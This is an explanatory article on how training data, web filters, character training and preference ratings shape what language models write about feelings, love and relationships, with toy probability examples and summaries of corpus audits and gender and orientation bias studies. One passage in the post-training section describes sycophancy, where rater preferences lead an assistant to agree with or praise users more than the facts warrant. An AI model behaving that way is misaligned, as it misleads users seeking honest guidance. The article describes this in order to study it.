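# How training data shapes what language models say about emotion, love and relationships

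## How language models learn to write about feelings

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. The assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models learn how people write about feelings first from an enormous collection of human writing, and then from a much smaller set of examples and ratings that the developer chooses. Nobody programs in rules for comforting a widower or answering a question about jealousy. Researchers can test how much of what a model writes about emotion, love and relationships comes from its training material, and from which part of it, which is a separate question from whether the model feels anything.

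Most people use assistants for things other than emotional support. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, were "affective conversations", personal exchanges that a user begins out of an emotional or psychological need. The study started from about 4.5 million conversations and excluded requests for stories and fictional dialogue. Models also write about feelings in response to those requests, so the subject comes up more often than the figure suggests.

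Newer figures are higher, but they measure different things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of Claude.ai conversations asked for personal guidance, including on health and money. OpenAI data reported by Newsday put casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection together at 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double their share in August 2024. The highest figure comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), the document puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about conflicts with other people. OpenAI has not published the document. Only the ChatGPT message share has a comparable earlier figure, so only it is evidence of growth.

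### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the program compares this prediction with the true next token and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to reduce the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

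Suppose a toy corpus (body of text) contains the words "she read his message and felt" 100 times, each time followed by *happy*, *hurt* or *nothing*. The sentences come from romance novels, a relationship forum and private diaries.

| Source | happy | hurt | nothing | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Forum | 4 | 32 | 4 | 40 |
| Diaries | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Whole corpus | 37 | 48 | 15 | 100 |

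A model that gives the three words probabilities of 37%, 48% and 15% has an average penalty of 1.00 per sentence, using natural logarithms. The penalty would be 1.10 if it gave each word a third, and 1.61 if it gave *hurt* 90% and the others 5% each. The proportions in the corpus give the lowest possible average penalty, so training pushes the model towards them. The calculation depends only on which words follow "felt" in the corpus, not on what women feel when they read messages.

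A real model also uses the text before the phrase. If that text reads like a forum post, the best prediction gives *hurt* a probability of 32 out of 40, or 80%. If it reads like a romance novel, *happy* gets 60%. The same model can therefore write about the same message in quite different ways, depending largely on how the request is worded.

### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training stage. It applies the procedure above to web pages, books, forums, code and other text. Most of the material about feelings enters at this stage, though hardly anyone selects it to teach a model about feelings. Novelists, columnists, people with a grievance and other writers chose what to write about. The developer then decides which sources to collect, which documents to discard with quality filters, and in what proportions to combine the rest (the training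 mixture). The resulting base model continues text and has no settled manner of its own. After a post about a breakup, it may write a kind reply, a cruel one, or another post by somebody else.

Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn a base model into an assistant. Usually, contractors, staff or another model first write answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model on them by the same next-token method. This is called fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. If the example answers to "my husband has stopped talking to me" offer sympathy and then suggest a counsellor, the model will tend to answer that way. At this stage, the model's replies depend a good deal on the developer's written guidelines and the habits of whoever writes the examples.

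The next stage uses preference data. A rater sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one. The developer can use many such choices to train a preference model, a second network that predicts which reply a rater would pick. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely.

If raters prefer consoling answers to blunt ones, training on their ratings will make the assistant more consoling. A preference for agreement may make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises users more than the facts warrant. AI models can also act as raters. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic generated relationship scenarios and had a separate copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles.

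### Character training

One part of post-training, called character training, deals directly with personality. Interconnects' *Character training*, a 2025 newsletter post, defines it as shaping the manner of a model's replies rather than their content. The model's persona is the consistent character that its replies then express.

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3 and describes the steps in *Claude's Character* (2024). Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. Claude generates messages a person might send that are relevant to a trait, writes several replies to each message based on the traits, and ranks the replies by how well they fit. The rankings train a preference model, which is then used to train Claude.

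One trait on the list has Claude say that it wants a warm relationship with the people it talks to, and that they should understand that an AI cannot develop deep or lasting feelings for them. So if Claude 3 told a user that it could not love them back, that statement more likely came from a line a researcher wrote than from a novel or a forum.

Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Interconnects that the procedure works "without any human data". That is true of the messages, replies and rankings, but people chose the traits and, according to Anthropic, researchers closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour. The Claude that wrote the replies had also learned to write from human text.

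Companies disclose few details beyond this. When OpenAI made its GPT-4o model chattier and freer with emojis in February 2025, Interconnects noted that the company had documented almost nothing about the change. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a version of the method that anyone can inspect. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a *loving* one, a gentle assistant that validates feelings and offers hopeful support. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given those statements and answered a set of prompts. The smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without the statements. The team then trained it on the pairs of replies using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply, here the teacher's, more probable relative to the other and needs no separate preference model. The smaller model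 then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and the team fine-tuned it on all of these.

The change is mostly in tone. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused in one line. The *loving* and *sarcastic* versions also refused, but the *loving* version gently suggested healthier approaches and the *sarcastic* version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

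To measure such changes, Maiya and colleagues told each model to pick one of two traits without naming it, then answer a real user's message in that character. A judge model inferred from the reply which trait the model had picked. From some 25,000 replies, they ranked about 150 traits. The rankings of three models from different companies correlated at 0.44 on average before character training and 0.87 afterwards. On this measure, a modest amount of synthetic text removed much of the difference in manner left by the companies' own training. But the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred replies. The training and the test therefore both depended on how that model portrays and recognizes each trait, so the 0.87 may somewhat overstate the method's effect.

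### Gap and skew

People often explain a model's behaviour by what its training data contains or lacks. It helps to distinguish a *gap*, where material is absent or nearly absent from the data, from a *skew*, where material is present but in different proportions, or from different viewpoints, than in a stated reference.

Calling a corpus skewed means little without stating what it is being compared with. The writers on a breakup forum might match their country's population exactly by age and sex, but their posts would still give a poor picture of everyday life, because hardly anyone posts about an ordinary evening with a spouse. Expert advice is another possible point of comparison, and OpenAI's MentalHealthBench provides an expert standard for replies. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries helped build the test, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats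 de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*, and it checks, among other things, whether an assistant asks for enough information.

Suppose the developer drops the forum from the toy corpus. Sixty sentences remain, and the best prediction becomes 55% *happy*, 27% *hurt* and 18% *nothing*. Compared with the full corpus, this is skewed towards happiness. Now suppose the reference is everyday life instead, and a survey finds that women feel happy after 20% of such messages, hurt after 10%, and nothing in particular after 70%. (These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented.) By that standard, the full corpus was already badly skewed, since people seldom write about messages that made them feel nothing in particular. Dropping the forum brings the share of *hurt* closer to everyday life but moves the share of *happy* further from it.

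If all 100 sentences are deleted, a program that only counts can no longer make a prediction. A neural network still can, because it treats similar contexts similarly and so draws on related text. For example, the remaining corpus might have sentences that begin "she opened his letter and felt" and continue with *happy* 70% of the time, *hurt* 20% and *nothing* 10%. It might also have sentences that begin "she read her manager's email and felt", where the figures are 10%, 40% and 50%. If the model gives the letters three-quarters of the weight and the emails one-quarter, it predicts 55%, 25% and 20%. If it weights them equally, it predicts 40%, 30% and 30%. Real networks do not compute a simple average like this, but their predictions also depend on how far they treat a message from him like a letter or an email, and the remaining sentences do not settle that.

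Post-training can also change these probabilities, even if the corpus stays the same. If raters' preferences double the weight of *happy* relative to the other two words, its probability rises from 37% to 54%, while the others fall from 48% to 35% and from 15% to 11%.

| What happened | happy | hurt | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Forum removed (skew) | 55% | 27% | 18% |
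| All 100 sentences removed (gap), model leans mostly on letters | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Full corpus, then ratings that favour *happy* | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Everyday life (invented reference) | 20% | 10% | 70% |

A removed source, a missing topic and a rater's taste each bring *happy* to 54% or 55%, so researchers cannot tell which one is responsible from the excess of happy endings alone.

The evidence comes from several kinds of study. A corpus audit counts particular kinds of sentences in the training text, but does not show what a model learns from them. In a behavioural test, a model finishes the same sentence many times and researchers compare its answers with a reference, which can reveal a skew but not its cause. The most direct evidence of cause comes from a controlled training experiment, in which researchers train one model with text from a particular source, such as a forum, and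 another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the two.

Data attribution starts from a single reply and estimates which training documents made it more or less likely. Other researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to an emotion such as hurt, then artificially add such a pattern to see how the output changes. This technique, called steering, gives evidence about how the model produces a reply, but not about where the pattern came from. Observing deployed assistants shows what users receive after all the training stages, but the effects of each stage are hard to separate.

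The model's 55% in the toy example came from its data, since it had nothing else to go on, but no sentence in the corpus described what she felt when she read his message. Saying that the model learned the answer from the data is therefore true but explains little.

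## What training text contains and leaves out about emotional life

The toy corpus had 100 sentences, so it was easy to see what was in it. Real corpora contain hundreds of millions of web pages, too many for anyone to read. Researchers who audit them usually use models to label or rate the text, or a sample of it. Few audits were designed to study love or feelings, but several include relevant figures.

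### Romance in BookCorpus

BookCorpus is now mostly of historical interest. Around 2014, researchers in Toronto and at MIT built it by downloading free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. Google later trained BERT partly on it, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models. The researchers had published little about its contents. Bandy and Vincent obtained the original files and documented them in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021).

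Romance was the largest genre, with 2,880 of the 11,038 books, or 26.1%. Fantasy came next at 13.6%, and vampire books were a separate genre at 5.4%. These percentages include duplicates. Only 7,185 of the books were distinct, and the same book could appear in several genre folders.

How skewed that is depends on what it is compared with. Romance made up 16.0% of the 411,826 books that Bandy and Vincent found listed on Smashwords in 2021, and 18.0% of BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 collection that followed the original method. Smashwords hides adult erotica from its listings by default, so love stories, including erotic ones, probably made up more than 16% of the whole site.

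The books also came from a small group of writers. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most prolific tenth of authors had written 59% of the words. If BookCorpus had the same ratio of authors to books, it had a little over 3,000 authors, and about 300 of them may have written more than half of it. Bandy and Vincent single out one romance about a policeman and a girl from a coffee shop, tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on the site. They worry that models trained on many such books would reproduce the books' gender stereotypes, but they did not test any model.

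BookCorpus does little to explain what a current model writes about love. It contained just under a billion words, while Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, has more than three trillion tokens, most of them from the web. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) sampled twelve of Dolma's sources in Dolma's own proportions, leaving out code, scientific papers and similar material. Web pages and online news made up 84% of that sample. Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, supplied 5%, and Reddit another 5%. Commercial developers seldom publish their mixtures and may well use more books, but there is no reason to expect a quarter of their text to be self-published romance.

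### The C4 blocklist

When most of the training text comes from the web, its content depends heavily on which pages the developer removes. The most closely studied case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used it to train the T5 model. One of their cleaning rules deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist. The list was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, and it included the word "sex".

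*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 had 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A long memoir, even one that mentioned sex only once, was more likely to be removed than a short product description.

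The rule also affected the model's vocabulary. Google built T5's English tokens from the cleaned text, which no longer contained the listed words, so T5 processed "sex" as "s" followed by "ex".

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed. They used a standard algorithm to sort the pages into 50 clusters by their words, giving more weight to words that were common on a page but rare elsewhere. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained pages on medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

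They then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "lesbian", "Christian" and "women", and measured how strongly each was associated with deletion. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the share of pages that mention the term, p(y) is the share that the blocklist deletes, and p(x, y) is the share for which both are true. Suppose the blocklist deletes 100 of 1,000 pages. All numbers in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

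| Term | Pages that mention it | Of these, deleted | Ratio inside the logarithm | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lesbian | 20 | 10 | 0.010 / (0.020 × 0.100) = 5 | 1.61 |
| women | 200 | 25 | 0.025 / (0.200 × 0.100) = 1.25 | 0.22 |

A page that mentions "lesbian" is five times as likely to be deleted as the average page. More pages that mention "women" are deleted in total, but each one is only slightly more likely to be deleted than average. If a term had no connection with deletion, the ratio would be 1 and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be zero.

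In the real data, words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "homosexual", had the highest PMI, well ahead of words for race and ethnicity. Pages that name an orientation are probably more likely to mention sex. But a page about a husband and wife hardly ever calls them heterosexual, whereas a page about two married women may well use "lesbian". A story about a gay couple could therefore be at greater risk than the same kind of story about a straight couple.

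Dodge and colleagues read some of the deleted pages to see whether they were harmless, since a high PMI does not show this. In a random sample of 50 deleted pages, they judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex dating and marriage. With so few pages, either percentage could easily be off by ten points. Most of the deleted pages with these words were the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, but a substantial minority were not.

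The audit provides evidence of a skew in C4 but not of a gap, because it did not count how many pages about same-sex relationships survived. It also did not train a model on each version to see whether the replies differed.

The blocklist also affected whose writing remained in C4. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model of American dialects, itself trained on tweets. The blocklist deleted 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. C4 is also skewed by location. The United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 C4 pages, and India hosted only 3.4% as many. Hosting is a rough guide to where writers live, because websites often use servers abroad, but the skew is still relevant to how C4 represents marriage in India.

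### Newer filters

Developers now have many alternatives to a blocklist, and these remove quite different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. They identified named people, looked up their gender and origin in the database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

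The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries, or from minorities with roots there, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Pornography partly explains the difference, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed.

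A second word list, derived from a database of hate speech, removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. One of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to", so filtering with this list would delete sentences merely for stating who someone's spouse is. Three toxicity classifiers, which estimate how abusive a sentence is, also removed less than 1%, but they often disagreed about which sentences to remove. A widely used profanity checker flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by the classifier used for Dolma.

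The largest losses came from quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a collection the developer considers good. One such filter, trained to prefer pages like those Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. But it worked poorly as a safety filter, keeping 69.3% of the sentences that the other methods had flagged as harmful.

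These results concern people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and Stranisci and Hardmeier did not measure sexual orientation or relationship content. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether newer filters still delete pages about same-sex couples. The results do show that the direction of the skew depends on the filter, so the C4 result does not apply to filters in general. For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can check the skew. The reports on ten of the model families in the survey, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a filter for harmful pretraining text, though the companies may have used one.

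An earlier study, *AboutMe* by Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), used the "about me" pages on which people describe themselves to see whose websites ten filters kept. Some of the quality filters acted largely as topic filters, favouring certain subjects whether or not the developer had meant them to.

### How much text is about social life?

It is easier to see which topics a filter keeps most often when every page has a topic label. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Social Life, and one of 24 formats, such as Personal Blog or News Article. The team used a large language model to label about 100,000 pages, trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels, and ran them on a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens. On pages where the large model's topic label was high-confidence,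 the small topic classifier gave the same label 93.5% of the time.

Social Life, the category closest to this subject, covers family, friends, relationships and community. It made up 4.8% of the corpus, about the same as Religion. Adult content made up 1.1%.

Wettig and colleagues then applied two popular quality filters and kept roughly the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens under each. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each category's share of the tokens.

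| | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| **Formats** | | | |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
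| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the share of text in the Social Life category by almost three-quarters. It kept about 15% of all tokens, but only 4% of those on social life, compared with 33% of those on health. The loss of writing about friends and family was a side effect of selecting pages that would be useful in a classroom, since personal writing, such as an account of a falling-out with a sister, is seldom useful for teaching.

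DCLM-fasttext left the share of Social Life almost unchanged and nearly tripled the share of Creative Writing. So two filters that are both meant to select for quality would give a model rather different amounts of ordinary people's writing about each other. Because of its reference collection, DCLM-fasttext was also more likely to keep pages that resembled a conversation with GPT-4, so one model's writing influenced which human pages later models would learn from.

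Even at 1.3%, a topic is underrepresented rather than missing. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that share would be 13 billion tokens, many times the size of BookCorpus. A developer who wants a different proportion can sample more from a topic, as Wettig and colleagues did when they trained small models on different mixtures.

Each page is labelled only with its most prominent topic, so the Social Life figure does not measure the share of text that deals with feelings. Under the labelling rules, an excerpt from a novel about a first date belongs under Social Life, not Literature. A page on depression goes under Health, a celebrity's divorce under Entertainment and a campaign for same-sex marriage under Politics. FineWeb-Edu more than doubled the share of Health and reduced the shares of blogs and comments, so it may give a model more clinical explanations of grief and fewer accounts by grieving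 people. That is a guess, since the labels do not separate mental health from the rest of medicine.

WebOrganizer does help by labeling topics and formats separately. To check how much they overlap, the team divided PMI by log [ 1 / p(x, y) ], which makes 1 the maximum. (In the invented example above, this turns the 1.61 for "lesbian" into 0.35.) Most pairs of topic and format scored close to zero, so knowing that a page is about relationships is fairly little help in predicting whether it is a blog post, a news story or a tutorial.

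### Emotion and conflict in Dolma

Johnson and colleagues split Dolma pages into three-sentence passages and rated how about 13 million of them are written, using 11 dimensions. Five concern characters: whether the passage shows events through someone's eyes (focalization), how central feelings are, how central thoughts are, whether anyone's condition changes, and whether there is conflict. Four concern the setting, and two concern the order and causes of events.

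The scale for emotion runs from 1 to 5. A passage gets a 1 if it does not refer to anyone's feelings, a 3 if feelings are noticeable but do not dominate, and a 5 if they dominate and the reader has direct access to them throughout. Descriptions of behaviour, such as trembling hands before a job interview, count towards the score, but descriptions of what the person feels inside count for more.

People could not rate 13 million passages, so the team worked in stages. They first rated 400 passages by hand, with one author doing most of the work. They then compared three large models' ratings with the human ones and chose Gemma 4 31B to rate another 25,000 passages. Finally, they trained a small model on Gemma's ratings and used it to rate all 13 million.

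The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Human raters agreed with each other at 0.71 for emotion and 0.77 for conflict. On 200 held-out passages, the small model agreed with the human ratings at 0.71 for emotion and 0.72 for conflict. The model therefore agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good enough for comparing large groups of passages but not for trusting any single score.

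Most scores for emotion and the other four character dimensions were close to the minimum, even though the team chose three-quarters of the sample from passages that a classifier judged to be narrative. The average web page in Dolma presumably contains even less about what anyone feels, since most of Dolma's text has no characters.

Reddit and the old books in Project Gutenberg scored high on both conflict and focalization, which means telling events from someone's point of view, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Among topics, social life and literature scored high on focalization and history scored low. Writing about crime and law scored high on conflict but low on focalization, as one would expect of court reports. The formats with the most focalization were creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections, and FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of all four.

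Focalization, or showing events through somebody's eyes, is a fair guide to emotion here because such passages usually give that person's thoughts and feelings too. Scores for the three had an average correlation of 0.75. Johnson and colleagues therefore expect a training mixture heavy on Reddit to be rich in inner life and poor in physical detail and plot. Passages with more inner life also tended to say a little less about where and when things happened (a correlation of −0.23).

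Choosing a source is still a crude way of choosing emotional text, because a developer who doubled the share of Reddit would get more unemotional passages along with the emotional ones. Reddit passages differed from one another slightly more than passages in the corpus as a whole, whereas Wikipedia passages were much more alike. In one Reddit passage printed in the study, somebody wants a design that symbolises growth. In another, somebody describes forgiving a woman for years of abuse and giving up the hope of having her as a mother.

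The ratings do not record which emotion a passage expresses, so a page about a happy engagement and one about a divorce could both score 5. The study can therefore show where people write about feelings, but not whether love looks happier or sadder in Dolma than it is in life. Three sentences are also too few to show a feeling that develops over a chapter.

These audits cover only pretraining text. Some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, also publish the example replies and preference data they use in post-training, and researchers could rate those for emotion in much the same way. But rating how central feelings are would miss some of what matters in post-training, such as whether raters rewarded replies for agreeing with the user.

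### What people seldom write down

An audit that compares a filtered corpus with an unfiltered one can't show what the unfiltered web already leaves out. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes reporting bias, which makes how often people write about something a poor guide to how often it happens. In the text the paper examined, "murdered" was more common than "hugged" or "blinked", though people blink thousands of times a day. Writers leave out what readers already know and mention what is unusual. The paper is about programs that try to learn general facts about the world from text, but a language model trained to predict text has the same difficulty.

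The same bias may apply to relationships. Hardly anyone posts about an ordinary evening with a spouse, and novelists mostly skip such evenings too, because nothing happens in them. If so, quarrels, affairs and proposals take up far more of the text than of the lives it describes. This seems very plausible, but it rests on an analogy with blinking. To measure it, researchers would need to compare a corpus with a record of ordinary life made in some other way, for instance by prompting people at random moments to note what they are doing and feeling. None of the audits above includes such a comparison.

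Training text probably contains little private talk. Common Crawl collects public pages, so it misses what couples say to each other at home and most of the messages they send. One of WebOrganizer's 24 formats is for transcripts of speech and has 2.5% of the tokens, but its examples are interviews, court hearings, films, podcasts, lectures and speeches, in which people are nearly always talking for an audience. None of the formats is for private letters or messages. Some private messages do reach the web, for example when somebody pastes a boyfriend's text into a forum and asks what he meant, but these are messages that somebody found puzzling or upsetting. For other private talk, a model relies largely on dialogue that novelists and screenwriters invented.

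Advice forums select their writers more directly, and the effect can be strong. Suppose that out of 1,000 couples, 900 are content and 100 are in serious trouble. If the forum gets one post each about 1% of the content couples and 20% of the troubled ones, it has 9 posts about content couples and 20 about troubled ones. Troubled couples are 10% of the population but the subject of 69% of the posts. These rates are invented, and none of the studies above estimated the real ones. Collecting more posts would not correct the imbalance, because the share stays at 69% as long as the rates are the same.

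In online threads about relationships, usually only one partner posts, so the other's version is missing. The people who reply enjoy giving advice to strangers or recognise their own divorce in the story. Readers then vote some of the replies up. Each of these selection steps could skew the advice, but the direction and size of the effect would have to be measured.

The first of these selections may suit an assistant. People who ask it about their marriage probably have marital problems too, so forum posts may resemble its users better than a representative survey of couples would. The missing outcomes seem more serious. Training text can contain thousands of replies that tell somebody to leave, but most posters never come back to say whether they did and whether they were glad of it. Those who do come back are again likely to be the ones with something to report.

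## Whether models' replies show the same skews

Researchers use behavioural tests to look for such skews in finished models' replies. They usually change one detail of a question, such as a name or a gender, and compare the answers. Several of the best-known tests used models that companies have long since replaced, and newer tests do not always produce the same results.

### Anger for men, sadness for women

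*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on 7,586 events from ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people described times when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The researchers told each model to be a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion it would feel during an event, such as a serious argument with someone dear. They used three wordings of the instruction for each gender, so each model answered six times per event. Removing answers of more than one word left about 213,000.

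| Answer | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |

Assuming the answers were split about evenly between men and women, anger made up roughly 12% of the answers for men and 7% of those for women. The gap was largest in the Llama 2 family. Llama 2 70B gave anger about five times as often for men as for women, while Mistral 7B and GPT-4 showed smaller differences. The event still mattered a great deal, since when a model gave anger for a man, it also gave anger for a woman facing the same event 53% of the time.

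To check the answers against what people had felt, the team ran Llama 2 13B again and made it choose from the survey's seven emotions. Answering as a man, the model correctly labelled 93% of the anger events, but only 51% of its anger labels were correct. Answering as a woman, it correctly labelled just 49% of the anger events, but 81% of its anger labels were correct. The model overused sadness when answering as a woman, much as it overused anger when answering as a man. It correctly labelled 98% of the sad events, but fewer than half of its sadness labels were correct.

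Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes rather than experience. The survey supports this only in part. Respondents were asked for examples of all seven emotions, so the survey contains nearly the same number of events for each, regardless of how often respondents were angry in daily life. Researchers can use it to show that a model misreads particular events, but not to find out whether men are angry more often than women.

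One of the three instructions told the model it was "critical" to stay true to the characteristics of its role. That wording encourages the model to let gender affect its replies, so the test shows how a model plays a man when told to, which may differ from what it assumes about a man it reads about.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models attribute different emotions to men and women. The team took 1,000 machine-written captions of photographs, each describing a person and a situation, and paired each with a gender-swapped copy. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, picked the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. For each model and emotion, the team tested whether the number of times the emotion was picked for men and for women differed by more than chance would explain.

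Only 4 of the 155 tests found a difference at the usual 5% threshold, and none of the four concerned anger or sadness. Chance alone would produce about eight if gender made no difference. The statistical method was not very sensitive, because it treated the two sets of captions as unrelated even though they came in pairs that differed only in gender. It should still have detected a gap like the one in the 2024 study.

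The change of question probably explains a good part of the improvement, since even the small and fairly old TinyLLaMA showed no significant difference. The stereotype persists in newer models when they play a role. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) assigned models the part of a romantic companion, and Llama 3 models in a male role chose anger disproportionately often compared with those in female or neutral roles. An AI boyfriend may therefore be an angrier character than an AI girlfriend.

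The problem seems to extend beyond one-word answers. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote free text. For 19 of 24 psychological attributes, most models leaned towards the gender that research on stereotypes predicts.

### Which pairs a model takes for couples

A model's guesses about who is in love with whom can also be skewed. Sancheti, An and Rudinger tested this in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024), using conversations from film scripts. They replaced the characters' names and asked Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to choose the relationship from 13 labels, of which "lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" counted as romantic. To compare genders, they used 271 conversations without words that reveal a character's gender, such as "sir" or "father".

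The main measure was recall, the share of romantic conversations that a model labels as romantic. Llama 2 7B had a recall of 69% when the names were replaced by X and Y. With real names, its recall was lower for two names of the same gender than for a man's and a woman's name, and lowest for two men's names. The other two models showed similar trends.

This may partly reflect how models treat women rather than how they treat same-sex couples. When the team named only one speaker and left the other as X, Llama 2 7B's recall was 60–64% with a man's name and 65–71% with a woman's. The model may associate women with romance, which would lower the figure for two men even without prejudice against gay couples. In the other two models, recall with men's and women's names differed by less than four percentage points, and not always in the same direction.

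Llama 2 7B was also poor at the task. About 78% of the 271 conversations were romantic, so a program that called all of them romantic would be right 78% of the time. With the names hidden, the model was right in 80% of the cases where it said romantic. It also called about 63% of the non-romantic conversations romantic, a rate calculated from the published figures. The names clearly changed its guesses, but those guesses had little to do with the dialogue. A model that could answer "unclear" might have shown less bias, or at least more uncertainty, but that label was not available.

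To test for racial bias, Sancheti and colleagues compared pairs of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White names. They found no strong evidence of bias against interracial couples. Recall was lower for pairs with an Asian name and lowest, at 68%, for pairs of two Asian names, probably because the model could not distinguish men's Asian names from women's. A simple classifier trained to guess gender from the model's internal representation of a name was right for 99.9% of White names and 96.4% of Black names but only 53.3% of Asian names, no better than always guessing the more common gender. The lower recall for Asian names may therefore not reflect prejudice about couples.

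All the conversations were originally between a man and a woman, so the test doesn't show how models read dialogue written for a same-sex couple. The result is consistent with the skew from the C4 blocklist, which deleted some harmless pages about gay and lesbian couples. But Meta has not published Llama 2's training text, and films with few gay couples could have had the same effect.

More recent results, from other tasks, look quite different. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a sentence about a nurse and "his partner" at the altar. Three other models judged each continuation, and their scores averaged 68% for a heterosexual couple and 20% for a same-sex couple. Same-sex couples make up far less than 20% of marriages. But people are more likely to write "his partner" about a man with a husband than about a man with a wife, so "his fiancée" or "the person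 he loved" would presumably give different figures.

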